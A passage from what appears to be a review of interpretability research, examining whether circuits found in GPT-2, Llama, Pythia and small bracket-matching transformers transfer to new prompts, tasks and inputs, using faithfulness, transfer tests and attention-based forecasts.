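This suggests that GPT-2 small may flag both names as repeats and then act mainly on the giver's flag. If so, the algorithm's second step misdescribes which repeats affect the answer. But the evidence is weak, because the post measures only attention and reports no patching to show which heads change the answer.

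The three experiments all add one extra "Mary", but the logit difference drops by about 2.3 in the test by Wang and colleagues, 1.4 in DoubleIO and 0.2 in the park test. An algorithm that only counts names would treat these cases alike. Grammar may explain the spread. In "Mary had a good day" and "Mary was happy", "Mary" is the subject of a clause, as "John" is, whereas in "Mary Park" it is part of a place name. The templates also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show whether grammar is the cause.

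### Refitting the circuit to the new prompts

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the circuit search on the new prompts. They recovered all 26 original heads for both DoubleIO and TripleIO. The number of edges rose from 110 to 120 for DoubleIO and to 130 for TripleIO, and the added edges were extra inputs to heads already in the circuit. If every original edge survived, the Jaccard overlap with the original circuit's edges is 0.92 for DoubleIO and 0.85 for TripleIO.

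The refitted circuits have a faithfulness of about 0.77 and 0.78, slightly below the 0.8 that automated searches usually require and well below the original circuit's 0.895 on its own prompts. Multiplying these figures by the model's scores gives the refitted circuits logit differences of roughly 1.6 on DoubleIO and 1.0 on TripleIO. So the refitted circuits, like the model but unlike the original circuit, weaken as the mentions of Mary increase.

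Most of the improvement is on TripleIO, where the gap between circuit and model shrinks from 1.95 to about 0.27. The gap shrinks much less on DoubleIO, where the original circuit overshoots the model by 0.60 and the refitted one falls short by about 0.49.

The order of the two names also had an effect, which Nainani and colleagues trace to head 2.2. This is one of the previous token heads, which work at the word after the first "John". If the prompt opens "John and Mary went", that word is "and". If it opens "Mary and John went", it is "went". The algorithm ignores order entirely, and an average over both orders can hide a head that behaves differently in each. (Later researchers found that IOI prompts don't all run through one circuit in any case.)

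### Did the circuit generalise?

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". This is fair as a claim about component reuse, since the new searches on prompts that break the algorithm returned the same 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. But overlap is a weak guide to whether circuits share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits for a copying task could differ in structure but still work on one another's inputs, and shared heads may do different things on different prompts.

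The evidence suggests that the circuit does not transfer faithfully. Isolated as before, it scored about 29 per cent above the model on DoubleIO and nearly 160 per cent above it on TripleIO. Anyone who used the circuit to predict the model would have expected a strong preference for "Mary" on TripleIO, but the model's preference had fallen by about two thirds. Someone who only wants a set of heads that can still do the task may call this a success.

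The stated algorithm did no better, since it gave no name where the model gave one. A added rule for ties, for example that the model drops the name of whoever acts last, would need testing on other prompts before it counted as a prediction, because it would have been chosen to fit the DoubleIO results.

The best evidence that the circuit helps forecast errors comes from Wang and colleagues. They used their understanding of duplicate detection to choose a type of prompt that should be hard for the model, and its error rate rose more than thirtyfold. This is a real but limited success. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit, given enough effort. They also predicted that errors would become more common, but not how common or on which prompts. In the "Mary Park" test, the same reasoning would have led them to expect the model to have far more trouble than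 it did.

The refitted circuits can't count as predictions, because the researchers needed the new prompts to find them. A 120-edge circuit that they found on DoubleIO describes the network's behaviour on DoubleIO. To test whether it predicts anything, they would have to freeze it and run it on prompts they hadn't used to find it. TripleIO and sentences like the one about Mary Park would be obvious choices.

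### The same heads in a different task

Repeating Mary's name in the prompt doesn't change the task, since the model still has to predict who got the drink. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether the IOI heads also take part in a different task, one with no people in it. They used the larger GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on the new task. They first confirmed that it has an IOI circuit with the same groups of heads. The main difference is that its one active negative mover, head 19.1, helps the model by making the repeated name a less likely prediction, unlike the negative movers in GPT-2 small.

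In the new task, called coloured objects, a prompt might describe a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. A solved example comes first, to show the model that it should answer with a colour. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three objects' colours, but it was right only 49.6 per cent of the time.

The process begins as in IOI. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" in the question has occurred before. Three heads that the researchers call content gatherers (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) then collect this information at the end of the prompt and direct the mover heads towards a colour. The mover heads copy that colour into the output. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers from carrying information from the question to the end of the prompt, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about what guessing among three colours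 would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers made no difference.

In IOI a repeated word marks a name to avoid, but in the coloured objects task it marks the object whose colour the model should copy. The two circuits still share most of their heads. Merullo and colleagues took the top 2 per cent of heads for each task and found 32 different heads, of which 25 (78 per cent) appear in both circuits. Of the other seven, three content gatherers appear only in the coloured objects circuit, while three inhibition heads and the negative mover appear only in the IOI circuit.

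The inhibition heads are active in the coloured objects task too, but they don't do the job they do in IOI. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so their output doesn't help the mover heads avoid the wrong colours. Replacing that output with output from another prompt improved the model's logit difference by 1 to 3 per cent.

Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the connection from inhibition heads to movers still worked, better input to the inhibition heads should repair the model's errors. They forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5 per cent when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1 per cent when they changed only the negative mover.

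The accuracy figures overstate the result, because the researchers had to know the right answer to point the heads at the wrong ones. The negative mover's result is unsurprising, since that head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads are a better test. In IOI they work mainly by changing where the movers attend, and they did the same here. The movers attended less to the wrong colours and as much or more to the right one, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

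This is stronger evidence than the refitted IOI circuits provide. Merullo and colleagues used what they knew from one task to predict how particular heads would respond to an intervention in another, and the heads responded as predicted. But they were predicting the effect of altering the model, and knowing the IOI circuit would not have let them predict that the unaltered model fails on half of these prompts.

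The 78 per cent overlap is also a favourable case. The researchers chose coloured objects because that task already seemed to need a strategy like IOI's. They also compared IOI with two less similar tasks. The IOI circuit contained 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for the greater-than task and 4 of the 16 in the circuit for naming a country's capital. These overlaps would be lower still if they were measured, like the 78 per cent figure, against all the components in either circuit.

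Even for IOI and coloured objects, the overlap shrinks in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each task and found five in common in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, four of the top IOI heads acted as movers in both tasks, and one acted as a negative mover in both. It would therefore have been wrong to predict that the same heads would matter most in both tasks in GPT-2 XL, and more accurate to predict that both tasks rely on heads that copy from a list of options.

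## Do all prompts for one task run through the same circuit?

Automated searches average their scores over many prompts, so they return one circuit even when the model handles half the prompts one way and half another. This may happen with IOI, because Nainani and colleagues and Miller and colleagues both found that the order of the two names affects the circuit's results. If a model uses several mechanisms for one task, a circuit found on some of the task's prompts may poorly predict the model's behaviour on the others, even when a human reader sees no difference between them.

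### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit search would reveal such a mixture by deliberately combining prompts from two tasks that need different computations. One task was addition, as in "10 + 50 =", and the other was entity binding, in which the model has to remember which object is where. For example, if the prompt has medicine in box D and a rose in box C, the model should complete a sentence about the contents of box D with "medicine".

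They ran the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Each circuit kept the top 5 per cent of the model's connections. They then measured normalised faithfulness on new prompts from each task.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
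| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Comparing its connections with those of the single-task circuits does reveal its origin, since 15 per cent appear only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, 28 per cent in both and 2 per cent in neither.

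The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with a task of completing a repeated sequence. Once IOI made up 30 per cent of the prompts, the circuit found on the mixture was already 88 per cent as faithful on IOI as a dedicated IOI circuit.

Not every mixture gives this result. With a cruder gradient method, the circuit found in Llama on the half-and-half mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. So averaging can merge two mechanisms or lose one of them.

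### Moving a circuit between versions of one task

Rai and colleagues then looked for several mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the number of people or boxes, the phrasing and word order, or the vocabulary. They found a circuit for each variant and tested transfer in both directions between variants that differed in one respect. This gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

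A transferred circuit has to compete with the circuit found on the target prompts themselves. If F(C, j) is the faithfulness of circuit C on variant j, then

shortfall(i → j) = F(C_j, j) − F(C_i, j)

The transfer counts as a failure if the shortfall is larger than a noise floor, which the researchers estimated by resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 0.056.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
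|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures to transfer involves entity-binding prompts that list eight items in eight boxes. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on the eighth-item questions scored 0.93 on them. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own prompts, but its detailed results give 0.80.) The eighth-item circuit showed no shortfall on first-item questions, so transfer between this pair works in only one direction. The mechanism for the eighth item may include everything the first item needs, or the two mechanisms may only partly overlap.

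Because one-way transfer is ambiguous, Rai and colleagues base their argument mainly on the seven pairs where transfer fails in both directions. Three of these are entity-binding pairs, each made up of the eighth position and an earlier one. Another consists of IOI prompts about three people and prompts that mention the recipient again, much as DoubleIO does.

The other three come from a single change to IOI, which replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". Transfer failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on letters. On the name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60 and the name circuit scored 0.73. The replacement also changes what the model has to predict, because the prompt now ends in "gave a drink to Person" and the next word is a letter instead of a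 name.

The counts in the table don't show how large the differences are. A very small shortfall can count as a failure if the noise floor is low. In the addition task, no transferred circuit fell more than about 0.03 short, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way. Overshooting always counts as success, however large it is. In Qwen, the circuit found on prompts with eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, where the two-box circuit scored 1.11. The eight-box circuit can do the two-box task, but its output would be a poor prediction of the model's.

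### Tracing a single prompt

Another way to look for several mechanisms is to trace a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a method that explains why each attention head attends where it does.

A head at position d scores each position s by matching a query against a key. The researchers split this match into separate channels using a standard matrix factorisation:

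score(d, s) = Σ_k σ_k · (x_d · u_k) · (v_k · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, u_k and v_k are the pair of matching directions that define channel k, and σ_k is the channel's strength. Since the residual stream is the sum of what earlier components have written to it, the researchers can calculate each component's contribution through each channel, which they call a signal. The trace then proceeds backwards.

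1. The researchers start with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer.
2. For each head among them, they rank the incoming signals by their effect on where the head attends.
3. They remove signals from the top of the list until the head's attention to the chosen position falls below a threshold. The signals they had to remove become the connections in the trace.
4. They repeat this for the heads that sent those signals, until there are no more to explain.

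This method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. It selects signals whose removal would redirect attention. The traces are not quite circuits in the sense used for the 26-head IOI circuit, because the traced components don't have to produce the right answer on their own. The method also doesn't explain what caused an MLP to send a signal.

Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with both name orders and 15 different wordings, using only prompts the model answered correctly. They grouped the traces by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the traces fell into two groups that matched the order of the names, and wording made no clear difference within them. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the traces fell into many smaller groups that followed the wording.

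The split in GPT-2 small comes largely from head 9.9, one of the name movers. It helps produce the answer in both name orders, but very different signals direct its attention in each. When the giver comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark the recipient, "Kelly", with a signal that the researchers label "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly".

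If the recipient comes first, that cue would pick out the giver. The trace then contains more general signals about parallel or repeated structure. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that the S-inhibition heads work mainly through position. However, a language model wrote the labels, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. For Pythia-160M, the groups show that the traces vary with wording, but not why.

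Name order had a larger effect than language. When the researchers traced IOI prompts in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model, the traces grouped first by name order and then by language.

Two different traces can come from the same circuit. Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits in GPT-2 small transfer between the two name orders. On recipient-first prompts, the circuit found on giver-first prompts scored 0.55, almost as high as the 0.59 of the circuit found on recipient-first prompts. The reverse transfer failed: on giver-first prompts, the recipient-first circuit scored 0.52, against 0.85 for the giver-first circuit. The giver-first circuit can therefore handle both orders about as well as any circuit the search found, even though head 9.9 receives different signals in each. A circuit made of connections between whole heads can't distinguish two signals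 that travel along the same connection.

### Grouping prompts before the search

If prompts for one task do run through different mechanisms, researchers could separate the prompts before looking for circuits. Rai and colleagues do this. They score every connection on each prompt separately and record which connections account for 99 per cent of the total score. They then compress these lists to 20 numbers per prompt, use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers, and run the usual circuit search on each group.

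On a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small, the algorithm found seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It also separated the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in both directions. In the IOI pairs, every prompt fell into a group dominated by its own variant, as did 87 to 99 per cent of the entity-binding prompts. Random grouping would give about 50 per cent.

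The circuits found on these groups were less distinct. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a clear separation in two of the seven. For pairs whose circuits transferred in one or both directions, the algorithm's groups were not consistently better than random ones. The researchers also told the algorithm how many variants each mixture contained, which they would not know for an ordinary dataset.

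To predict how a model will handle a new prompt, a researcher would also have to decide which group the prompt belongs to before choosing a circuit. Rai and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Different circuits that do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues the opposite, that circuits can look different even when the mechanism is the same. The paper varied only how common the words in the prompts were, and used a copying task in which the words' meaning could not confound the results. The model sees five random words, a target word and ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and should continue with the target.

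The researchers drew the words in each prompt from one of four frequency bands, based on word counts in the models' training data. A fifth, control condition used words from all four bands. The researchers matched word lengths across the bands and used only lowercase words, so that length and capital letters could not explain a difference. They extracted 75 circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models, five conditions and three sets of prompts per condition. They used ACDC, a search method that removes connections one at a time if doing so changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

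The circuits differed by band. In the four larger models, those for rarer words were slightly larger. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but the Jaccard index differed by only 0.013 to 0.032. Even circuits from the same band could differ a great deal. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet a circuit was about as accurate on another set of prompts from its own band.

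To find out what the circuits had in common, they counted how many conditions each connection appeared in. The connections that appeared in all five could not match the full circuit's accuracy by themselves, and in Pythia-1.4b they recovered only 14 per cent of it. But adding the connections that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in the four larger models. Connections that appeared in only one condition added almost nothing.

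The researchers also tested whether each band's additional connections helped mainly with that band. In Pythia-1.4b, adding them to the connections common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the same band and 73.3 points on the others. The paper describes these additions as specific to one band. But the gains match the full accuracy gap between the common connections and the full circuits, so the additions probably include many connections that several bands share. If so, the test mostly shows that whole circuits transfer between bands, which is still evidence that they do similar work.

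In another test, the researchers replaced the model's residual stream at the last position with the one from a different prompt. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, whether or not the two prompts used the same frequency band. This is weaker evidence for a shared circuit than it seems, because for most of the models the swap worked best in or near the last layer, where the residual stream may already contain the answer and little trace of how the model found it.

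A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are". Circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, and the connections common to most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. This time, rare words did not lead to larger circuits, so the earlier size difference does not seem to be a general effect of word frequency.

### Would the tests have noticed a real difference?

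A finding that circuits are interchangeable means little if the tests could not have detected two mechanisms. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two known rules. The first token of each prompt determined which rule applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it. The other was to ignore the rest of the context and look up the answer in a table the model had memorised during training.

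Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of those, the researchers confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLPs did the reverse. The researchers then applied the same circuit search and transfer tests to these six models.

| Comparison | Mean Jaccard overlap | Result of the transfer test |
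|---|---|---|
| Circuits for the same rule | 0.789 | Almost no loss of accuracy |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.211 | Mean accuracy of 57.7 per cent |

The tests scored each rule's answer against the other's, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Adding connections specific to one rule didn't improve performance on the other. The tests can therefore detect a difference of this size, but two rules that use separate components are an easy case. The result doesn't show that the tests would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components, as those for the two name orders in IOI may.

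The transfer test could also have missed small differences between frequency bands. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and smaller advantages were less likely to be detected. The circuits also do not distinguish between token positions or between the different signals inside a component, so they could not have revealed the kind of difference that Franco and colleagues found in head 9.9.

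The researchers found a small advantage for circuits on their own band, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. They argue that it is an artefact of resample ablation because it disappears under zero ablation and is not statistically significant under mean ablation. Neither check is very convincing for the larger models. Zero ablation reduced the accuracy gains in the three largest models to less than half a point, which left almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but varied too much to be statistically significant. The mechanism could still differ slightly between bands.

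### Scoring connections that the search left out

The way researchers isolate a circuit can also hide differences between circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes two methods. Edge-level scoring keeps the real values of only the connections that the search selected. Source-level scoring keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected even one of them.

The researchers compared the two methods on the connections common to all five frequency conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was about 12 per cent with edge-level scoring and about 97 per cent with source-level scoring, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. These connections are deliberately only part of each circuit, and a full circuit that already scores 88 per cent could not gain nearly as much.

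In a transfer test, source-level scoring can make two circuits look interchangeable even when neither contains all the connections the other task needs, because connections the search didn't select supply what is missing. A circuit that passes with source-level scoring may therefore fail with edge-level scoring, and only edge-level scoring tests the circuit the search found.

### How much circuits vary without a new mechanism

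The repeated extractions in the copying task showed that circuits can differ when nothing important about the prompts has changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examines this variation in the method that Rai and colleagues used. It treats a circuit as a statistical estimate that depends on the sample and should come with a measure of uncertainty, like an average from an opinion poll.

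The search uses a limited set of prompts to estimate each connection's average effect over all prompts of the relevant kind. It then includes or excludes each connection by comparing the estimate with a cut-off, so even a small change in the estimate can reverse the decision.

Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG and related methods on IOI, subject–verb agreement and the greater-than task, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In their resampling test, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. A dataset of this kind leaves out about 37 per cent of the original prompts on average. They repeated the full search on each one, then measured the overlap between the circuits and how often each circuit's answer differed from the model's. Separate tests used newly generated prompts, paraphrases and different search settings. (They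 did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which were too simple.)

They report that small changes to the prompts or settings led to very different circuits. Even when they measured the effects of connections exactly, for IOI in GPT-2 small, the effects varied widely between prompts. Gradient methods such as EAP-IG, which approximate these effects, added further error.

If a circuit found on a resampled dataset differs greatly from the original circuit, the model is unlikely to have switched mechanisms, because both datasets contain the same kinds of prompt. Paraphrasing the prompts, however, may change the mechanism as well as the estimate of the circuit.

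Variation between individual prompts also has two possible explanations. A connection with an average effect of 0.1 might have a small effect on every prompt, or an effect of 1 on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest. The second pattern would look like instability in a search that averages over all prompts, but it could come from a mechanism that the model uses only for certain prompts. The groups that Franco and colleagues found suggest that at least some of the variation in IOI is systematic.

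### What a failed transfer test shows

The findings look more contradictory than they are, partly because the researchers changed different things.

| Source | What the researchers varied | How they compared circuits | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | Number of people or items, phrasing, position and vocabulary | Transfer tests and overlap | Many transfers failed, mostly in one direction |
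| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording and language | Shared signals in single-prompt traces | Traces fell into distinct groups |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | How common the words were | Overlap, transfer tests and swapped activations | Circuits differed but worked interchangeably |
| Méloux and colleagues | Samples of prompts, paraphrases and search settings | Overlap and agreement with the model | Small changes gave very different circuits |

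A model may well copy rare and common words in the same way but find the first and eighth items in a list differently. So evidence about word frequency can't show whether the model uses the same circuit when the structure of a prompt changes.

It does show that different-looking circuits are weak evidence of different mechanisms, and the results of Rai and colleagues support this. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Even circuits found on two halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58. The number of connections two circuits share would therefore be a poor predictor of whether they transfer.

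A failed transfer test is better evidence because it measures what the circuit can do. The two-rule experiment shows that the test can distinguish mechanisms that are known to differ. But a circuit can also fail to transfer because the search removed connections that matter more for the new prompts than for the old ones.

This may have happened in the copying task. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on the two rarer bands reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on common words, while circuits found on the two more common bands reached 71.7 per cent on rare words. Rai and colleagues would probably count this as one-way transfer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the gap to the larger circuits for rare words, which contain more of the connections that work for either band. In the agreement task, where rare words did not lead to larger circuits, the gap reversed in four of the five models.

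Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same share of the model's connections, so differences in size can't explain why circuits fail on other prompts, but the quality of the search might. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit found on giver-first prompts scored 0.89 on prompts with an extra mention of the recipient, while the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.56. The giver-first circuit also scored higher on passive and three-person prompts than the circuits found on each of those. If the search can miss the better circuit for a variant, a circuit may fail elsewhere because of what the search missed rather than because the model uses a new mechanism.

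Changing the search method can remove a failure. With EAP-IG, the circuit found on prompts with the extra mention scored 0.55 on ordinary two-person IOI, well below the ordinary circuit's 0.73. When Rai and colleagues measured the effect of each connection by patching it directly, both circuits scored 0.94. The failure between names and letters remained under direct patching. The name circuit scored 0.62 on letters against the letter circuit's 0.90, and the letter circuit scored 0.65 on names against the name circuit's 0.94. These results and the failures in all three models make the change from names to letters the best evidence of different mechanisms within IOI, although the change in the final word of the prompt may partly explain these failures.

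Another gap in the evidence is that Rai and colleagues estimated their noise floor by resampling the prompts on which they tested each circuit, without repeating the search that produced it. The floor therefore excludes the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured. Repeated searches on the copying task gave circuits that worked almost equally well, so this omission may matter little. But those searches used ACDC on a different task, so the comparison is uncertain. Repeating the search several times for each variant would show how often two circuits for the same prompts fail to transfer to each other's test sets.

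A successful transfer also doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism, since the circuit found on addition and entity binding together worked on both tasks. The giver-first IOI circuit may also contain parts of several mechanisms.

If the search misses connections that the model uses on new prompts, the circuit can predict the wrong output there even though the mechanism hasn't changed. A more careful search might fix this. But if the model has switched to another mechanism, searching the old prompts more carefully won't help, because those prompts may never activate the components that matter on the new ones.

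## Can models that agree on familiar inputs follow different rules on new ones?

Two networks that give the same answers on every familiar input may follow the same rule, or different rules that give the same answers on those inputs. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on a task where either could happen, then tested them on inputs where the rules give different answers.

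The models had to label strings of round brackets as True or False. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, and c(j) the number of closing brackets. For a string of n symbols, the two rules are:

- Equal count: the string is True if o(n) = c(n).
- Proper nesting: the string is True if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

"(())" is True under both rules. "))((" is True under equal count because it has two brackets of each kind, but False under proper nesting because it starts with a closing bracket.

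In the training data, half of the strings satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and half satisfied neither, so a model could learn either rule and label every string correctly. The 1,000 new strings had equal counts but improper nesting. A model that checks only the counts would label them all True, while one that checks nesting would label them all False. Li and colleagues report the share labelled False as accuracy, though the training data give no reason to treat nesting as the right rule.

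The models had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. Training used one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to remove unnecessary parts of a model. For each combination, the researchers trained 15 models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings.

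### The rules that the models learned

On the new strings, the scores ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Sixty-six models labelled every new string True, as the equal-count rule requires, and 61 of these had one layer. Another 28 labelled at least 90 per cent of the new strings False, but only three of these followed the proper-nesting rule on every string. The three-layer models varied widely.

Depth and weight decay had the most influence on which rule a model learned. No one-layer model learned nesting, and two-layer models were the most likely to learn it. Weight decay made nesting more common in two-layer models and equal count more common in the others. Chance also mattered. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or data order moved the score on new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

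Accuracy on familiar strings showed none of this. Models that came to follow the nesting rule often settled on it long after they had mastered those strings.

### A shortcut that familiar strings don't reveal

When Li and colleagues grouped the models by their outputs on the new strings, they found a cluster for each rule and a third they had not planned for. The 18 models in the third cluster labelled a new string True if it started with "(" and False if it started with ")". About 55 per cent of the new strings start with ")", so these models scored about 55 per cent. All 18 were among the 30 models with one layer and no weight decay.

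The models can't have been using the first symbol alone on familiar strings, because half of the False strings there start with "(", so the shortcut would get a quarter of all familiar strings wrong. The researchers suggest that the shortcut comes from a "vestigial circuit", a leftover from early training that the model learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on new ones. In support, they found that many one-layer models seem to go through a phase of relying on the first symbol during training, which doesn't last if there is weight decay. But they did not isolate such a circuit.

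A simpler explanation, in which the model labels a string True only if its counts are equal and it starts with "(", would fit the same answers. Every properly nested string starts with "(", so this rule makes no mistakes on familiar strings. All the new strings have equal counts, so under this rule their labels depend only on the first symbol.

| String | Kind | Equal count | Proper nesting | First symbol | Combined rule |
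|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Familiar | True | True | True | True |
| (()( | Familiar | False | False | True | False |
| )))( | Familiar | False | False | False | False |
|)( | New | True | False | True | True |
| ))(( | New | True | False | False | False |

If this is right, the model has nothing to suppress, because it has learned to count and to check the nesting condition only at the first position. Under either explanation, the first-symbol check has no detectable effect on familiar strings but determines the answer to every new one.

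Inspecting such a model only on familiar strings could therefore be misleading. Li and colleagues didn't run a circuit search on these models, but a search that ranks components by their effect on familiar answers could drop the first-symbol check, which doesn't affect those answers. The resulting circuit could match the model perfectly on any number of familiar strings and still disagree with it on 55 per cent of the new ones.

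Ordinary language models also have components that are idle on one kind of text and important on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Llama 2-7B. Setting the output of attention head 16.25 to zero made the model much worse at predicting code from GitHub but hardly changed its performance on Wikipedia articles. On the articles, the head attends mostly to the first token. This token's value vector is very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

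*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) cautions that attention weights alone don't show whether a head is inactive, and also measures value vectors and head outputs. The ablation by Guo and colleagues is stronger evidence because it measures the effect on the model's predictions. But Llama 2 was presumably trained on code, so code would be new only to a researcher who had studied the model on Wikipedia articles, and she could find the head by trying other text from the training data. In the bracket task, by contrast, no training string has both equal counts and improper nesting, as the new strings do.

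### Simplified models that match only on familiar inputs

The same problem can affect an explanation of a single model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a common way of interpreting an attention head, which is to keep only the few directions in which its keys and queries vary most. Researchers then treat the simplified model as a stand-in for the original, as they do with an isolated circuit.

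Two-layer transformers were trained on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They predicted the right closing bracket every time on familiar bracket patterns, nearly every time on new patterns, and about 75 per cent of the time on strings with deeper nesting.

The researchers then simplified the second-layer head, which finds the most recent bracket that is still open. With only four dimensions for its keys and queries, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but on new patterns it often failed where the original succeeded.

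Another simplification had the opposite problem and would have made the model look more capable than it was. When the researchers made the head put all its attention on its top-scoring position, the simplified model matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the reduced keys and queries keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, and lose finer detail that matters on harder strings. They chose the dimensions using 1,000 training strings, so a broader sample might have narrowed the gap. The choice of sample can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other simplification wasn't fitted to data and still failed on deeper nesting.

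They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though more deeply nested Java caused no noticeable drop. Agreement was lowest on words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying a single head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on these words to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. They simplified only one head at a time, and note that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger differences.

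### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues also examined whether the way a model processes familiar strings indicates which rule it will follow on new ones. They started from the depth at each position, d(j) = o(j) − c(j). In the string "()))", for example, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and −2. Counting requires only the last depth, while a nesting check has to detect whether any depth is negative. They therefore looked for heads whose attention distinguishes negative depths from the rest.

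The researchers measured attention from the end-of-string token, where the model gives its answer. A head tracks depth on a string if it gives every position with negative depth more attention than every other position, or the reverse. They call it a hierarchical head if it does this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head followed nesting on more than half of the new strings. But only 68 per cent of the models that did so had such a head, so a forecast based on the head missed the rest.

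In a harder test, the researchers predicted the rules followed by models that had not been used to fit the predictor. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Random split of all 270 models | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
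| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On the random split, someone who knew only a model's depth, width and weight decay could predict its rule better than someone who had inspected its heads. On unseen combinations, the training settings did no better than chance. This was almost inevitable because all 30 models in each held-out group had the same depth and weight decay, so only one setting, the number of heads per layer, could distinguish them. More usefully, the heads still gave some information about models with nearly identical training.

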